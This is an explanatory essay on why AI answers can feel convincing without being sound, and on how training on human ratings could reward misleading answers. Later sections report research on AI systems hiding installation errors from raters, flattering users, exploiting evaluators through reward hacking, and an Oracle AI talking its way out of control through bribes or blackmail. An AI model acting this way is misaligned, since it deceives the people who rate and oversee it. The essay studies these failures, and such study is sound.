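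Loftus, Wegner, Rich, Zaragoza and the other psychologists used films, slides and news reports, so applying their results to chatbots takes some guesswork. A direct test of innuendo in AI answers would keep the facts and the source the same and vary only how the accusation reaches the reader. One group would read that Dana took over the accounts in April, another that Dana lost the customers, and a third the same sales figures with no mention of Dana. The researchers would then ask each group what caused the fall in sales, how sure they were, whether the assistant had said so, and how highly they rated the answer. The question about what the assistant had said matters most for catching hints, because people who misremember an inference as a statement are unlikely to realise that they never checked it.

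## Why an answer can feel understood when it is not

The smooth sales answer has very little content: "Sales declined as softer demand and shifting market conditions weakened momentum across the quarter." Unlike the hint about Dana, it contains no hidden accusation. Nobody can closely examine everything they read, so whether the manager notices how little the answer contains depends partly on how people decide what to examine.

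### How people decide what to scrutinise

The best-known theory of this is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. They used "elaboration" to mean how far a person scrutinises the relevant arguments in a message, according to TheorizeIt, a theory reference site. Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a textbook chapter, explains that a message can change attitudes by two routes, and people's motivation and ability determine which one they take. People on the central route weigh the arguments, while those on the peripheral route rely on cues that take little effort to use. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* gives examples of these cues, such as the speaker's apparent expertise, the number of arguments and the listener's mood.

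A manager who has to explain the fall in sales to the board tomorrow, and has the sales folder open, will probably take the central route and notice that the smooth answer contains no argument. The same manager reading it on a phone between meetings may judge it by its businesslike vocabulary. In the model, attitudes formed by the central route last longer and stand up better to counter-arguments. A belief formed from the answer's vocabulary should therefore be fairly easy to change if someone challenges it before the manager acts on it.

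Critics have questioned how well the model's tests measure scrutiny. Petty and Cacioppo compared strong arguments with weak ones, assuming that people who examine a message will respond more to the difference. But *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that their arguments differed both in strength and in how favourable the outcomes they described were. Someone may prefer "higher fees will pay for a library" to "higher fees will pay for a car park" without asking whether either is true. A large effect of argument quality might therefore show only that people respond better to arguments that describe outcomes they like.

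The model also makes scrutiny depend on motivation, but some checking seems to happen automatically. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites research in which readers slowed down at claims that contradicted what they knew, even when instructed to ignore the contradiction. Kubsch therefore separates the quick check, which always runs, from the reader's willingness to act on it. The manager could briefly doubt the word "momentum" and read on anyway.

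### Fluency and repetition

Fluency is how easy a message is to process. Hassan and Barber (2021) explain in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that ease and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. But people notice the feeling of ease more than its source. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, even printing a claim in a colour that contrasts more with the background can make it seem truer.

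Most of the evidence comes from experiments on repetition. Researchers typically show people statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then mix them with new ones and ask how true each is. People tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements. The average rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones, and the effect appeared at all four delays. Hassan and Barber showed some statements up to 27 times and found that people rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them.

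This effect has replicated well, although it looks larger in published studies than it is. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect.

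Ye and colleagues also report that the effect persists when people have the relevant knowledge or are rewarded for accuracy. It doesn't reliably appear for headlines written as questions. Ye and colleagues count at least the most extremely implausible claims as another exception, but *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites research that found the effect for very implausible claims too.

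Psychologists still disagree about whether fluency, the ease of processing a statement, is why repeated statements seem truer. According to the rival account, referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement refers to, and people judge truth by how coherent those links are. The effect of repetition can reverse when people have learned to associate ease with falsehood, which supports the fluency account. The dispute matters for AI answers because a polished sentence is easy to read even the first time. If referential theory is right, polish alone should have less effect than the repetition experiments suggest.

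The manager may read the smooth answer only once, so these experiments apply to it indirectly. But the answer itself contains repetition, since "sales declined", "softer demand" and "weakened momentum" mean nearly the same thing. A manager who asks again on Wednesday and gets a similar sentence would also see the claim a second time.

Believing a claim is different from feeling that one understands it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes research on how people judge their own learning. When material is hard to process, people usually expect to remember less of it, and they do remember less. Ease is therefore a reasonable guide to learning, as long as nobody has made the material easy by removing its content.

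### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
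3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Ratings fell after people tried to explain. Later researchers used two of the original studies to estimate the drop at 0.49 standard deviations. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result.

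Newer experiments have reproduced the drop but make it harder to interpret. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments. Two of them added a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

| Average change in self-rated understanding, on a seven-point scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
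|---|---|---|---|
| The thing people explained | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.21 |
| Things they did not explain | −0.54 | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| Control group, which explained nothing | no control group | −0.19 | −0.15 |

Some of the drop therefore comes just from rating a second time. The rest looks more like a general loss of confidence than the discovery of a particular gap, because people who had struggled to explain a zip also lowered their ratings for things like speedometers.

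Claims about wider effects have replicated less well. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013) reported that people's political views became more moderate after they tried to explain how a policy would work, but not after they listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. FORRT's replication database entry, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, records two failed attempts to repeat the study. In one, people still reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their views stayed about as extreme.

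Suppose a manager asks an AI why sales fell and gets the smooth answer that demand softened and conditions shifted. The manager could now list two reasons for the fall, but the answer would not help them write down each step from a cause to a cancelled order. They may not notice this, because they know what weak demand does to sales and can mistake that for knowing why demand weakened.

Rozenblit and Keil asked about things people already thought they understood. Reading a shallow explanation from an AI might also make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this can happen if readers think the source has given a deep explanation, which is plausible but still a conjecture. In related research on teaching, *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes learners as particularly prone to overestimate their understanding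 when someone explains things to them.

### Irrelevant technical detail

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more satisfying. One example was the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

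The study tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that novices and students gave to bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it made good explanations less satisfying to them.

Julia Fischer, a biologist at the University of Göttingen, used the curse of knowledge example in her lectures for years and kept getting different results. She and her colleagues pooled 887 students' ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff et al., 2024). The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad, circular one averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. Adding neuroscience made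 very little difference to the circular explanation's ratings and seems to have lowered the good one's.

That was a single example, so the team also ran an online study with 18 examples and 430 participants. Adding neuroscience raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. Participants at every level of expertise preferred good explanations, but by a surprisingly small margin. Väth and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople. The words therefore seem to have a real but modest effect. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2015), however, found little support for the popular claim that pictures of brains are unusually persuasive.

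The smooth sales answer resembles the bad explanations in these experiments because it restates the result as if it were the cause. Its phrase "shifting market conditions" is similar to what *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* calls a vacuous label, which can make an explanation more appealing without adding information. A manager who has never studied economics might find "a negative shock to regional demand elasticity" even more appealing. An experienced sales manager is more like Weisberg's experts and might find the jargon irritating.

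### Confident tone

People often hesitate or hedge when they don't know something, and listeners use this to judge how far to trust them. Maynard (2026) points out in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that a language model's false statements can be as polished as its true ones, so readers can infer much less from a lack of hesitation than they could with a person.

Kubsch describes what can go wrong using two terms from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well readers tell sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how much doubt they need before they stop trusting a claim. A confident tone gives the manager no new information about sales, so it can't improve their sensitivity, but it can change their criterion.

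Suppose right answers feel more convincing to a reader than wrong ones on average, and the two sets of impressions form bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the reader accepts answers above a criterion halfway between the centres, they accept 69 per cent of right answers and 31 per cent of wrong ones. If a confident tone lowers the criterion by half a standard deviation, they accept 84 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones. A developer who looked only at how often readers accepted right answers would think the confident tone had helped.

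There is less evidence here than for fluency or jargon. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet properly tested how vigilant readers remain when an AI system is confidently wrong. The smooth sales answer has no "probably" or "may have" in it, but it also makes hardly any claims that could turn out to be false, so it can sound confident with little risk of being wrong.

### Agreement with what the reader already thinks

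The quick check that Kubsch describes compares a claim with what the reader already believes, so it is only as reliable as those beliefs. A misconception can make a false claim seem right and a true one seem wrong. The manager blames the website for the fall in sales, so the flattering answer seems right, while the checkable answer, which mentions a price rise and cancelled orders, seems wrong. The smooth answer's phrase "softer demand" is too vague to contradict the manager's belief, and the manager can easily read it as blaming the website.

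Being good at reasoning may not help much. Maynard describes a 2017 study by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who were better with numbers were more politically polarised, because they used their skill selectively to defend conclusions they already favoured. That study was about politics, where people have loyalties to protect. A manager has less at stake in a theory about a website, although one who has publicly blamed the web team may feel there is more at stake.

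Repeating a climate-sceptical claim made it seem truer even to people who accepted climate science. Readers do compare claims with their beliefs, but a claim that feels easy to understand can still seem truer to them when it contradicts those beliefs.

### The case that people are hard to fool

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their colleagues argued in 2010 that people are much less gullible than many psychologists assume. They proposed that people have mechanisms of epistemic vigilance, because if listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them so easily that listening would stop being worthwhile. As Maynard summarises the theory, people check for reasons to doubt a message while they are comprehending it. They pay attention to whether the speaker is competent, means well and has been reliable before, and to whether the message makes sense given what they know. Mercier argued in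 2020 that most attempts at mass persuasion fail, including most propaganda and advertising.

Much of the evidence above is compatible with this. The illusory truth effect is small, and Ye and colleagues report that labelling a claim as plainly false can eliminate the effect. People at all levels of expertise preferred good explanations to circular ones. The witnesses in Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment largely discounted leading questions once they knew that a lawyer had written them.

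Newer research is mixed. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites one study in which an ideal statistical model best described how people weigh advice from someone who may have their own motives. It also cites a study in which listeners were not vigilant about the inferences a speaker led them to draw, which would help explain why innuendo works.

Sperber and colleagues also thought individuals didn't need to catch everything. In Kubsch's account of science as a network, each person only has to catch enough of the errors, because others will check the same claims later. A manager who reads an answer alone and acts on it that afternoon does so without those later checks.

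### A source that is fluent, tireless and usually right

If people are vigilant in this way, they should come to trust an assistant that has usually been right, and should check it less as its record improves. A simple calculation shows why this is sensible. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

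p × d × L > c.

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs $10,000, and that a check costs $150 of the manager's time and catches half of all errors. If the assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a check saves $500 on average, so it is worth making. If the assistant is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a check saves only $100 and isn't worth making. The manager then misses every error but is still better off, because errors cost $200 per answer on average, compared with $650 for errors and checking when the assistant was wrong more often.

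The manager doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the errors they notice. If the assistant is wrong 8 per cent of the time and the manager notices a quarter of the errors, it will appear to be wrong 2 per cent of the time. The manager will then stop checking too soon and notice even fewer errors. Fluency makes this worse if it hides mistakes, and so does speed, because the assistant can produce answers much faster than anyone can check them.

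An average error rate can also mislead. Kubsch cites an audit in which doctors judged 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions to be unsafe. In another test, a leading model drafted research proposals without access to the literature and fabricated 44.5 per cent of the references. Someone who has learned to trust an assistant on one kind of task may not know how unreliable it is on another.

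Maynard goes further and argues that such a source could get past people's vigilance even if it were accurate. An assistant really is fluent and helpful, and it shows no wish to profit from the user. Maynard's argument centers on these qualities, which he calls "honest non-signals". In a person, they would be evidence of knowledge or goodwill because they take effort, but a language model produces them with almost none. People have learned to discount an advertiser's boasts because they know that boasting is easy and can see the motive behind it. With an assistant, they may see neither how easily it produces these qualities nor a motive, and so find nothing to be suspicious of.

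The paper proposes four ways in which this might happen:

- Readers take fluent prose as a sign of knowledge.
- The assistant seems warm and competent, as a trustworthy expert would, although it has no stake in the outcome.
- Users ask it to do the evaluating too, with questions like "Is this argument good?"
- Developers train it to please people, so it tends to agree with them without the signs that usually give a flatterer away.

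Accurate answers are still a concern, because people who stop evaluating good answers may stop evaluating bad ones too. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, since they use these systems more and may overrate their ability to spot a problem. But they could just as easily be less vulnerable, because heavy use gives them more chances to learn where a system fails.

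Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that researchers have not yet tested directly. He expects the effect to be weaker when people are explicitly warned, the stakes are high, they have expertise, they get clear feedback about errors, or they compare the answer with other sources. People learned to be wary of advertising over the twentieth century and might do the same with AI, perhaps faster. So far, though, *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites evidence that adolescents and adults apply vigilance to AI unevenly, often going by how familiar or neutral the system seems.

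One weakness of the hypothesis is that accepting accurate answers from a reliable source is usually good judgement. Acceptance bypasses critical thinking only if it depends on the wrong things. By Kubsch's standard, readers are well calibrated if their trust fits the evidence they have, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Trusting an answer for its confident tone is bad calibration, even if the answer is right.

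An experiment could test whether Maynard or the defenders of human vigilance are right. Researchers could have people use an assistant for some weeks whose prose is equally polished on every topic but whose accuracy is much lower on some. If people learn to check its answers more on the less accurate topics, their vigilance is working. If they trust it equally on all topics despite having seen enough errors to know better, Maynard is right.

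### Clear writing that helps and clarity that replaces reasoning

Answers should still be well written. A coherent, valid argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, and readers are right to give it some credit for being easy to follow. The checkable sales answer is at least as easy to read as the smooth one, and its short sentences show the manager which claims to check against the emails.

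One quick way to tell the two apart is to change the stated cause and see whether the explanation still makes sense. "Sales declined as rising costs and changing customer priorities weakened momentum" reads just as well as the original, because nothing else in the sentence depends on which cause it names. If someone changed the March price rise in the checkable answer to a price cut, the rest of the answer would stop making sense, since customers rarely cancel because a price fell.

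A proper test would use readers, and Rozenblit and Keil's diagnostic question is a good starting point. Some managers would get the checkable answer, some the smooth answer and some no explanation. Researchers would ask how well they felt they understood the fall in sales, then give them a case neither answer had mentioned. For example, the company might be planning the same price rise in the south, where one customer accounts for a third of orders and has always bargained hard. The managers would be asked what is likely to happen and what the company should find out first.

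Let F be the average rating of felt understanding and T the average score on the new case, and compare each group with the managers who got no explanation:

gain in feeling = F(answer) − F(no answer)

gain in use = T(answer) − T(no answer)

An answer that helps people reason should raise both F and T. If an answer raises F but leaves T unchanged, people have relied on its clarity instead of reasoning. The group with no explanation is needed because an experienced manager might handle the southern case well whatever they read.

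A slightly different test would plant an error to see whether readers follow the steps as they go. Other managers could read a version in which the price rise had become a price cut, or in which the two customers accounted for "nine of the seven points". Kubsch's work suggests that the researchers shouldn't mention errors beforehand, because telling people to look for a mistake gives them a reason to check that they wouldn't ordinarily have. They could see who raises the problem unprompted, then ask everyone else about it, to separate people who couldn't find the error from people who could have but never looked.

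A manager could pass both tests after reading a clear but false explanation, so someone still has to check it against the sales folder.

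## Why training on human ratings could favour misleading answers

People worried about misleading answers from AI well before chatbots existed. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", a hypothetical system that only answers questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

Answers can be dangerous partly because they affect the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that a capable Oracle could talk its controllers into giving it more power by feigning benevolence, offering bribes or threatening blackmail. They deliberately assumed the worst, that at least one possible answer would get the Oracle released, but didn't claim to know how easy it is to manipulate people through answers.

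Their main proposal was to stop readers' reactions from affecting the reward. Occasionally, at random, the designers hide an answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the Oracle's answer, F is the true value, I is 1 if nobody sees the answer and 0 if somebody does, and S is a score that is highest on average when o is the best estimate of F. An answer that people read earns nothing, so persuading them earns nothing either. RLHF does the reverse, since it rewards an answer for how much a reader, or a model of one, likes it.

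Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small simulation of company profits, in which published predictions partly came true because investors believed them. A company that would otherwise make a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the Oracle publicly predicted 6. Under their formula, a public prediction of 10.5 would have come true exactly, so an Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could score perfectly by announcing 10.5 and thereby raising the profit to that level. The hidden-answer scheme avoids this, but it only works for questions that an automatic system can score.

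Even a true answer can mislead by leaving something out. *True understanding comes from passing exams*, a blog post about the same kind of system, gives the example of an AI that describes a strategy for reducing cancer but doesn't mention that it works by killing everyone. The post suggests rewarding the AI when its reader can answer a question drawn at random from a set far too large to memorise, which would reward something closer to understanding. But one commenter pointed out that most of the questions might be about details that don't matter to people, so a reader could do well and still miss the important one.

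Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, argues that developers could build a manipulative system without intending to. Training on "naive customer feedback" will tend to produce one that tells people what they want to hear and reinforces their misconceptions. Persuasion is also easy to train because feedback on it is quick and cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, with people reporting their opinions afterwards.

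Barnes was quite unsure how much this mattered. She gave a 15 per cent chance that highly persuasive AI would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up". She also thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals and seizing power.

### How approval can rise while judgement gets worse

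Some simple algebra shows why ratings could reward misleading answers. Suppose raters mark each answer as right or wrong. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, T the share of correct answers that raters approve, and F the share of wrong answers that they approve, which is the false positive rate. Then

approval rate = pT + (1 − p)F

judge accuracy = pT + (1 − p)(1 − F).

Approval and judge accuracy add up to 2pT + (1 − p), which doesn't depend on F. So if F rises while p and T stay the same, approval rises by exactly as much as judge accuracy falls.

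The table compares a model before training with two ways it might change.

| | Before training | More convincing when wrong | More often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (p) | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Correct answers approved (T) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers approved (F) | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Approval rate | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| Judge accuracy | 72% | 62% | 74% |
| Wrong share of approved answers | 25% | 35% | 18% |

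A developer who judged models only by approval would choose the one in the middle column, even though it is no more accurate than before and raters are worse at spotting its mistakes. The model would have to be right 85 per cent of the time to reach 74 per cent approval with F still at 40 per cent.

Persuading doesn't always pay better than being right, though. Raising p by Δp adds (T − F)Δp to approval, because each newly correct answer replaces a wrong one that raters would sometimes have approved anyway. Raising F by ΔF adds (1 − p)ΔF. Persuading therefore pays better when

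(1 − p)ΔF > (T − F)Δp.

Before training, T − F and 1 − p are both 0.4, so raising F by one percentage point increases the rating as much as raising p by one point. The middle column has the highest rating only because F rose by 25 points there, while p rose by 10 in the last column. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether training can change F or p more easily.

As a model gets better during training at passing off wrong answers, it gains less from being right. Once F has reached 65 per cent, T − F is only 0.15, so another point of p adds 0.15 points of approval, while another point of F still adds 0.4. But if the model is right 90 per cent of the time and F is still 40 per cent, a point of p adds four times as much approval as a point of F. The incentive to mislead should therefore be strongest on hard questions, where the model is often wrong and raters have trouble telling.

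In the worst case, raters approve incorrect answers more often than correct ones, so giving more correct answers lowers approval. This could happen if the raters are managers who mistakenly feel sure that their website caused a fall in sales and mark any other explanation as wrong.

Measuring judge accuracy can also fail to reveal the problem. In the earlier example, a confident tone raised the share of right answers that readers accepted from 69 to 84 per cent, and the share of wrong answers they accepted from 31 to 50 per cent. If 60 per cent of the answers are right, approval rises from 54 to 70 per cent. Judge accuracy also rises slightly, from 69 to 70 per cent, because readers accept more additional right answers than additional wrong ones. Developers would have to measure F separately to see that raters now accept half of all wrong answers.

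The algebra simplifies RLHF, in which raters usually compare two answers. It shows that raising F is one way to earn approval, not that training will raise F. Wen and colleagues later found that F rose in experiments with human raters.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who aren't gullible can still reward misleading behaviour if they don't see everything the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues studied this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their main example, an AI agent installs software and raters see only a log of the results. One of the packages is CUDA, which programs use to run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try to install it with an extra command that discards any error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or failed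 and hid the error.

Some made-up numbers show how hiding an error can lead to a higher rating. Suppose that a rater who saw everything would give 0 for skipping CUDA, −2 for failing openly and −3 for failing and hiding it. Let q be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The rater then gives that log −3q on average, which is higher than the −2 for an open failure whenever q is below two-thirds. If q is 0.2, a hidden failure gets −0.6 instead of the −3 it would get from a rater who saw everything. A successful install looks the same with or without the extra command, so always hiding errors doesn't lower the agent's rating when the install succeeds.

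The general result works in much the same way. Let J be the average true value of what the system does, and J_obs its average value as raters see it. Training on their ratings pushes J_obs up. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the system's work, counting zero where they don't overestimate it, and let E⁻ be the same for underestimates. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

Now compare the behaviour that is really best with the behaviour that looks best to raters, assuming that neither is best on both measures:

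1. Moving from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J.
2. The gap between J_obs and J therefore grows.
3. So E⁺ must rise, or E⁻ must fall, or both.

Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where raters overestimate a system more and its performance looks better to them as a result. They use "overjustification" for cases where raters underestimate the system less but its actual performance falls, because it gives up real value to make sure they notice its good work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting telling an advisor about last week's work, when 15 minutes would be enough and the student needs the rest of the time to plan what to do next.

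In the paper's example of overjustification, the agent successfully installs NumPy, a package for numerical computing, but the log normally doesn't mention it, so a suspicious rater may think the agent skipped the job. Suppose a success with no log message is worth 5 points, a success with a long and tedious log is worth 4, and skipping the job is worth 0. A rater who sees no message and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the installation succeeded gives 2.5 points, so the agent scores higher by producing the tedious log. Only raters who put the chance above 80 per cent would reward the better behaviour.

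For answers that are either right or wrong, E⁺ is (1 − p)F and E⁻ is p(1 − T). Approval exceeds the share of correct answers by E⁺ − E⁻. In the table above, this difference is 4 points before training and 14 points in the middle column.

The theorem doesn't measure how bad either failure will be. It assumes unlimited comparisons, and that the same events always look the same to raters. It also assumes raters' choices follow their beliefs fairly consistently, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic. If raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, the gap between J_obs and J would disappear, because they would know how often a log that shows no errors hides a failure.

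One partial solution is to tell the training process what raters believe when they see each log. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the agent learned the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. The training process couldn't work out from the simulated rater's choices how much to penalise a success with error messages switched off, because its log looked identical to that of an ordinary success.

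Chatbot users, too, often rate answers without seeing everything the chatbot read. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can read web pages its users never see, that users can still click thumbs up or down, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on this feedback. Someone who rates the hint about Dana without opening the sales folder doesn't know that the assistant left out the customers' emails about the price rise.

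### Whether correct answers are easier to defend

One reason for optimism is that correct answers are usually easier to support with evidence. If a rater asks for proof that the price rise caused the cancellations, the assistant can link to the emails. If it has wrongly blamed the website, it has to make something up or change the subject. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge rest on a similar hope. In the algebra, raters who ask for evidence keep T − F large, which makes being right worth more.

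This only helps with claims that raters check. Both sentences about Dana are true, and the smooth answer contains almost nothing that a record could contradict. A correct answer can also be harder to defend than a wrong one, for example if it needs statistics the rater doesn't know.

Barnes has a different reason for optimism. She makes an evolutionary argument, close to Sperber and Mercier's case for vigilance, that an untrusted stranger shouldn't have easy ways to change what people do in important matters through a short conversation. She notes that the measured effects of propaganda are mostly small, around one or two percentage points of vote share, and that only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017.

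That argument seems weaker for ratings. Approving an answer is a much smaller step than changing one's vote, and a paid rater who wrongly approves the website theory loses nothing when the company rebuilds its website. Many people also don't see their assistant as an untrusted stranger. Barnes herself thinks the main limit on persuasion so far has been the time available for personal conversation. She suggests that an AI someone talks to regularly might influence them about as much as a charismatic, opinionated spouse.

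When a problem is beyond the model's ability, training may only be able to change how convincing its answers are. For example, if the model can't work out why a company's sales fell, no amount of reward will make its explanation correct, but it can still learn to present its guess more convincingly.

### Limits on how far training moves a model

A reward model can be accurate on average and still badly overrate a few kinds of answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, explains that training then concentrates on those answers. If a reward model scores 99 kinds of answer correctly and greatly overrates the hundredth, a model trained hard enough will mostly give the hundredth. Researchers call this reward hacking. The penalty that keeps a model's answers close to those it gave before RLHF could stop training from finding the most effective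 ways to mislead.

Experiments suggest that the amount of training matters. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that, past a certain point, further training against a learned reward model lowered the score from a second, "gold" reward model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) instead describes the gold standard as human preference. If it was a model, the experiment shows that training can exploit a reward model's mistakes, but not that people would have been fooled.

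In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the evaluator was also a language model. Accuracy on reasoning problems first improved, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The trained model's reasoning became formulaic and included phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which seem to have persuaded the evaluator by exploiting its tendency to agree. A person might well find such phrases irritating, so this is weak evidence about human raters.

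A penalty for drifting from the original model reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee safety. *Evaluation Blindness* points out that reward hacking can happen while the model stays within the distance its developers allow, so the two curves they usually watch both look fine. Some misleading changes are also small. Adding "You were right about the website" to an answer changes only a few words, and if the original model already flattered people fairly often, the penalty for flattering them more would be low.

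Developers also can't simply make the penalty very large. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), penalising a model's changes can significantly reduce reward hacking, but it also restricts what training can achieve and can make the model perform worse. A large enough penalty would hold back both p and F.

### Paid raters and users

Whose ratings developers use probably matters too. Developers can give paid raters instructions, time and the sales folder, and can mix in questions with known answers to estimate F. If access to the folder raised T to 90 per cent and lowered F to 20 per cent, and 60 per cent of answers were correct, an extra point of p would add 0.7 points of approval, while an extra point of F would add only 0.4. Paying raters isn't enough by itself. Barnes mentions paid labellers as a cheap way to train a system to persuade, if developers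 just ask them for their opinions after a chat.

Users often know more about the subject than paid raters do, and they live with the results. The manager will probably find out eventually that fixing the website didn't bring the customers back. But they may have clicked thumbs up months earlier, and few people would go back to change their rating.

Paid raters and users may also reward different kinds of misleading answer. A compliment about the website theory should work better on the manager who came up with it than on a paid rater with no stake in it. Jargon about regional demand might work better on the paid rater, who has never met the customers. A developer who tested answers only on paid raters could therefore miss answers that mislead users. Direct comparisons of the two groups seem to be rare, so these are guesses.

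### Whether knowing how to manipulate helps to recognise it

If AI systems learn to manipulate people, other AI systems might be able to warn those people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, has suggested that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. He was thinking of deliberate attacks, but the argument also applies to training that favours misleading answers by accident.

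Suppose a vendor's assistant works by trial and error. It drafts twenty answers, predicts how the manager would react to each, and sends the hint about Dana because it is the most likely to get her blamed. A second assistant, just as capable but working for the manager, could make the same prediction. If it also knew about the price rise, it could warn the manager not to conclude that Dana was to blame.

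The second assistant could also protect its own judgement. It may normally treat the manager's opinion as evidence of what the manager would conclude after careful thought. Once it has seen the hint, it expects the manager to blame Dana whether or not she was at fault, so it should give that opinion less weight. Christiano argues that if the defender knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push the defender's conclusions in any direction the attacker can predict.

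Wei Dai, debating this with Christiano, objected that some manipulation looks like ordinary conversation. An attacker could discuss moral philosophy with someone for a long time and use a subtle mistake to steer them towards a chosen conclusion. If neither the person nor their assistant can tell good moral reasoning from bad, predicting that an argument will persuade the person doesn't help them detect the manipulation, because good arguments persuade people too.

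Christiano acknowledged a related weakness, which is that the attacker sees all twenty drafts while the defender sees only the one that arrives. The defender may be able to tell that the message makes Dana look bad, but not that nineteen fairer versions existed. He answered that the pattern would show up over time, as the errors kept going in the same direction. Suppose an honest assistant would cast suspicion on Dana in one answer out of twenty, and a manipulative one would do it every time. If the defender initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assistant is manipulative, that probability rises to about 2 per cent after one such answer, 29 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three.

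That calculation assumes the answers are independent. They wouldn't be if Dana really had lost the customers, because an honest assistant would also keep pointing to her. To tell an honest assistant from a misleading one, the defender has to judge the evidence about Dana as well as the pattern. That is feasible when there is a sales folder to check, but much harder for a question in moral philosophy.

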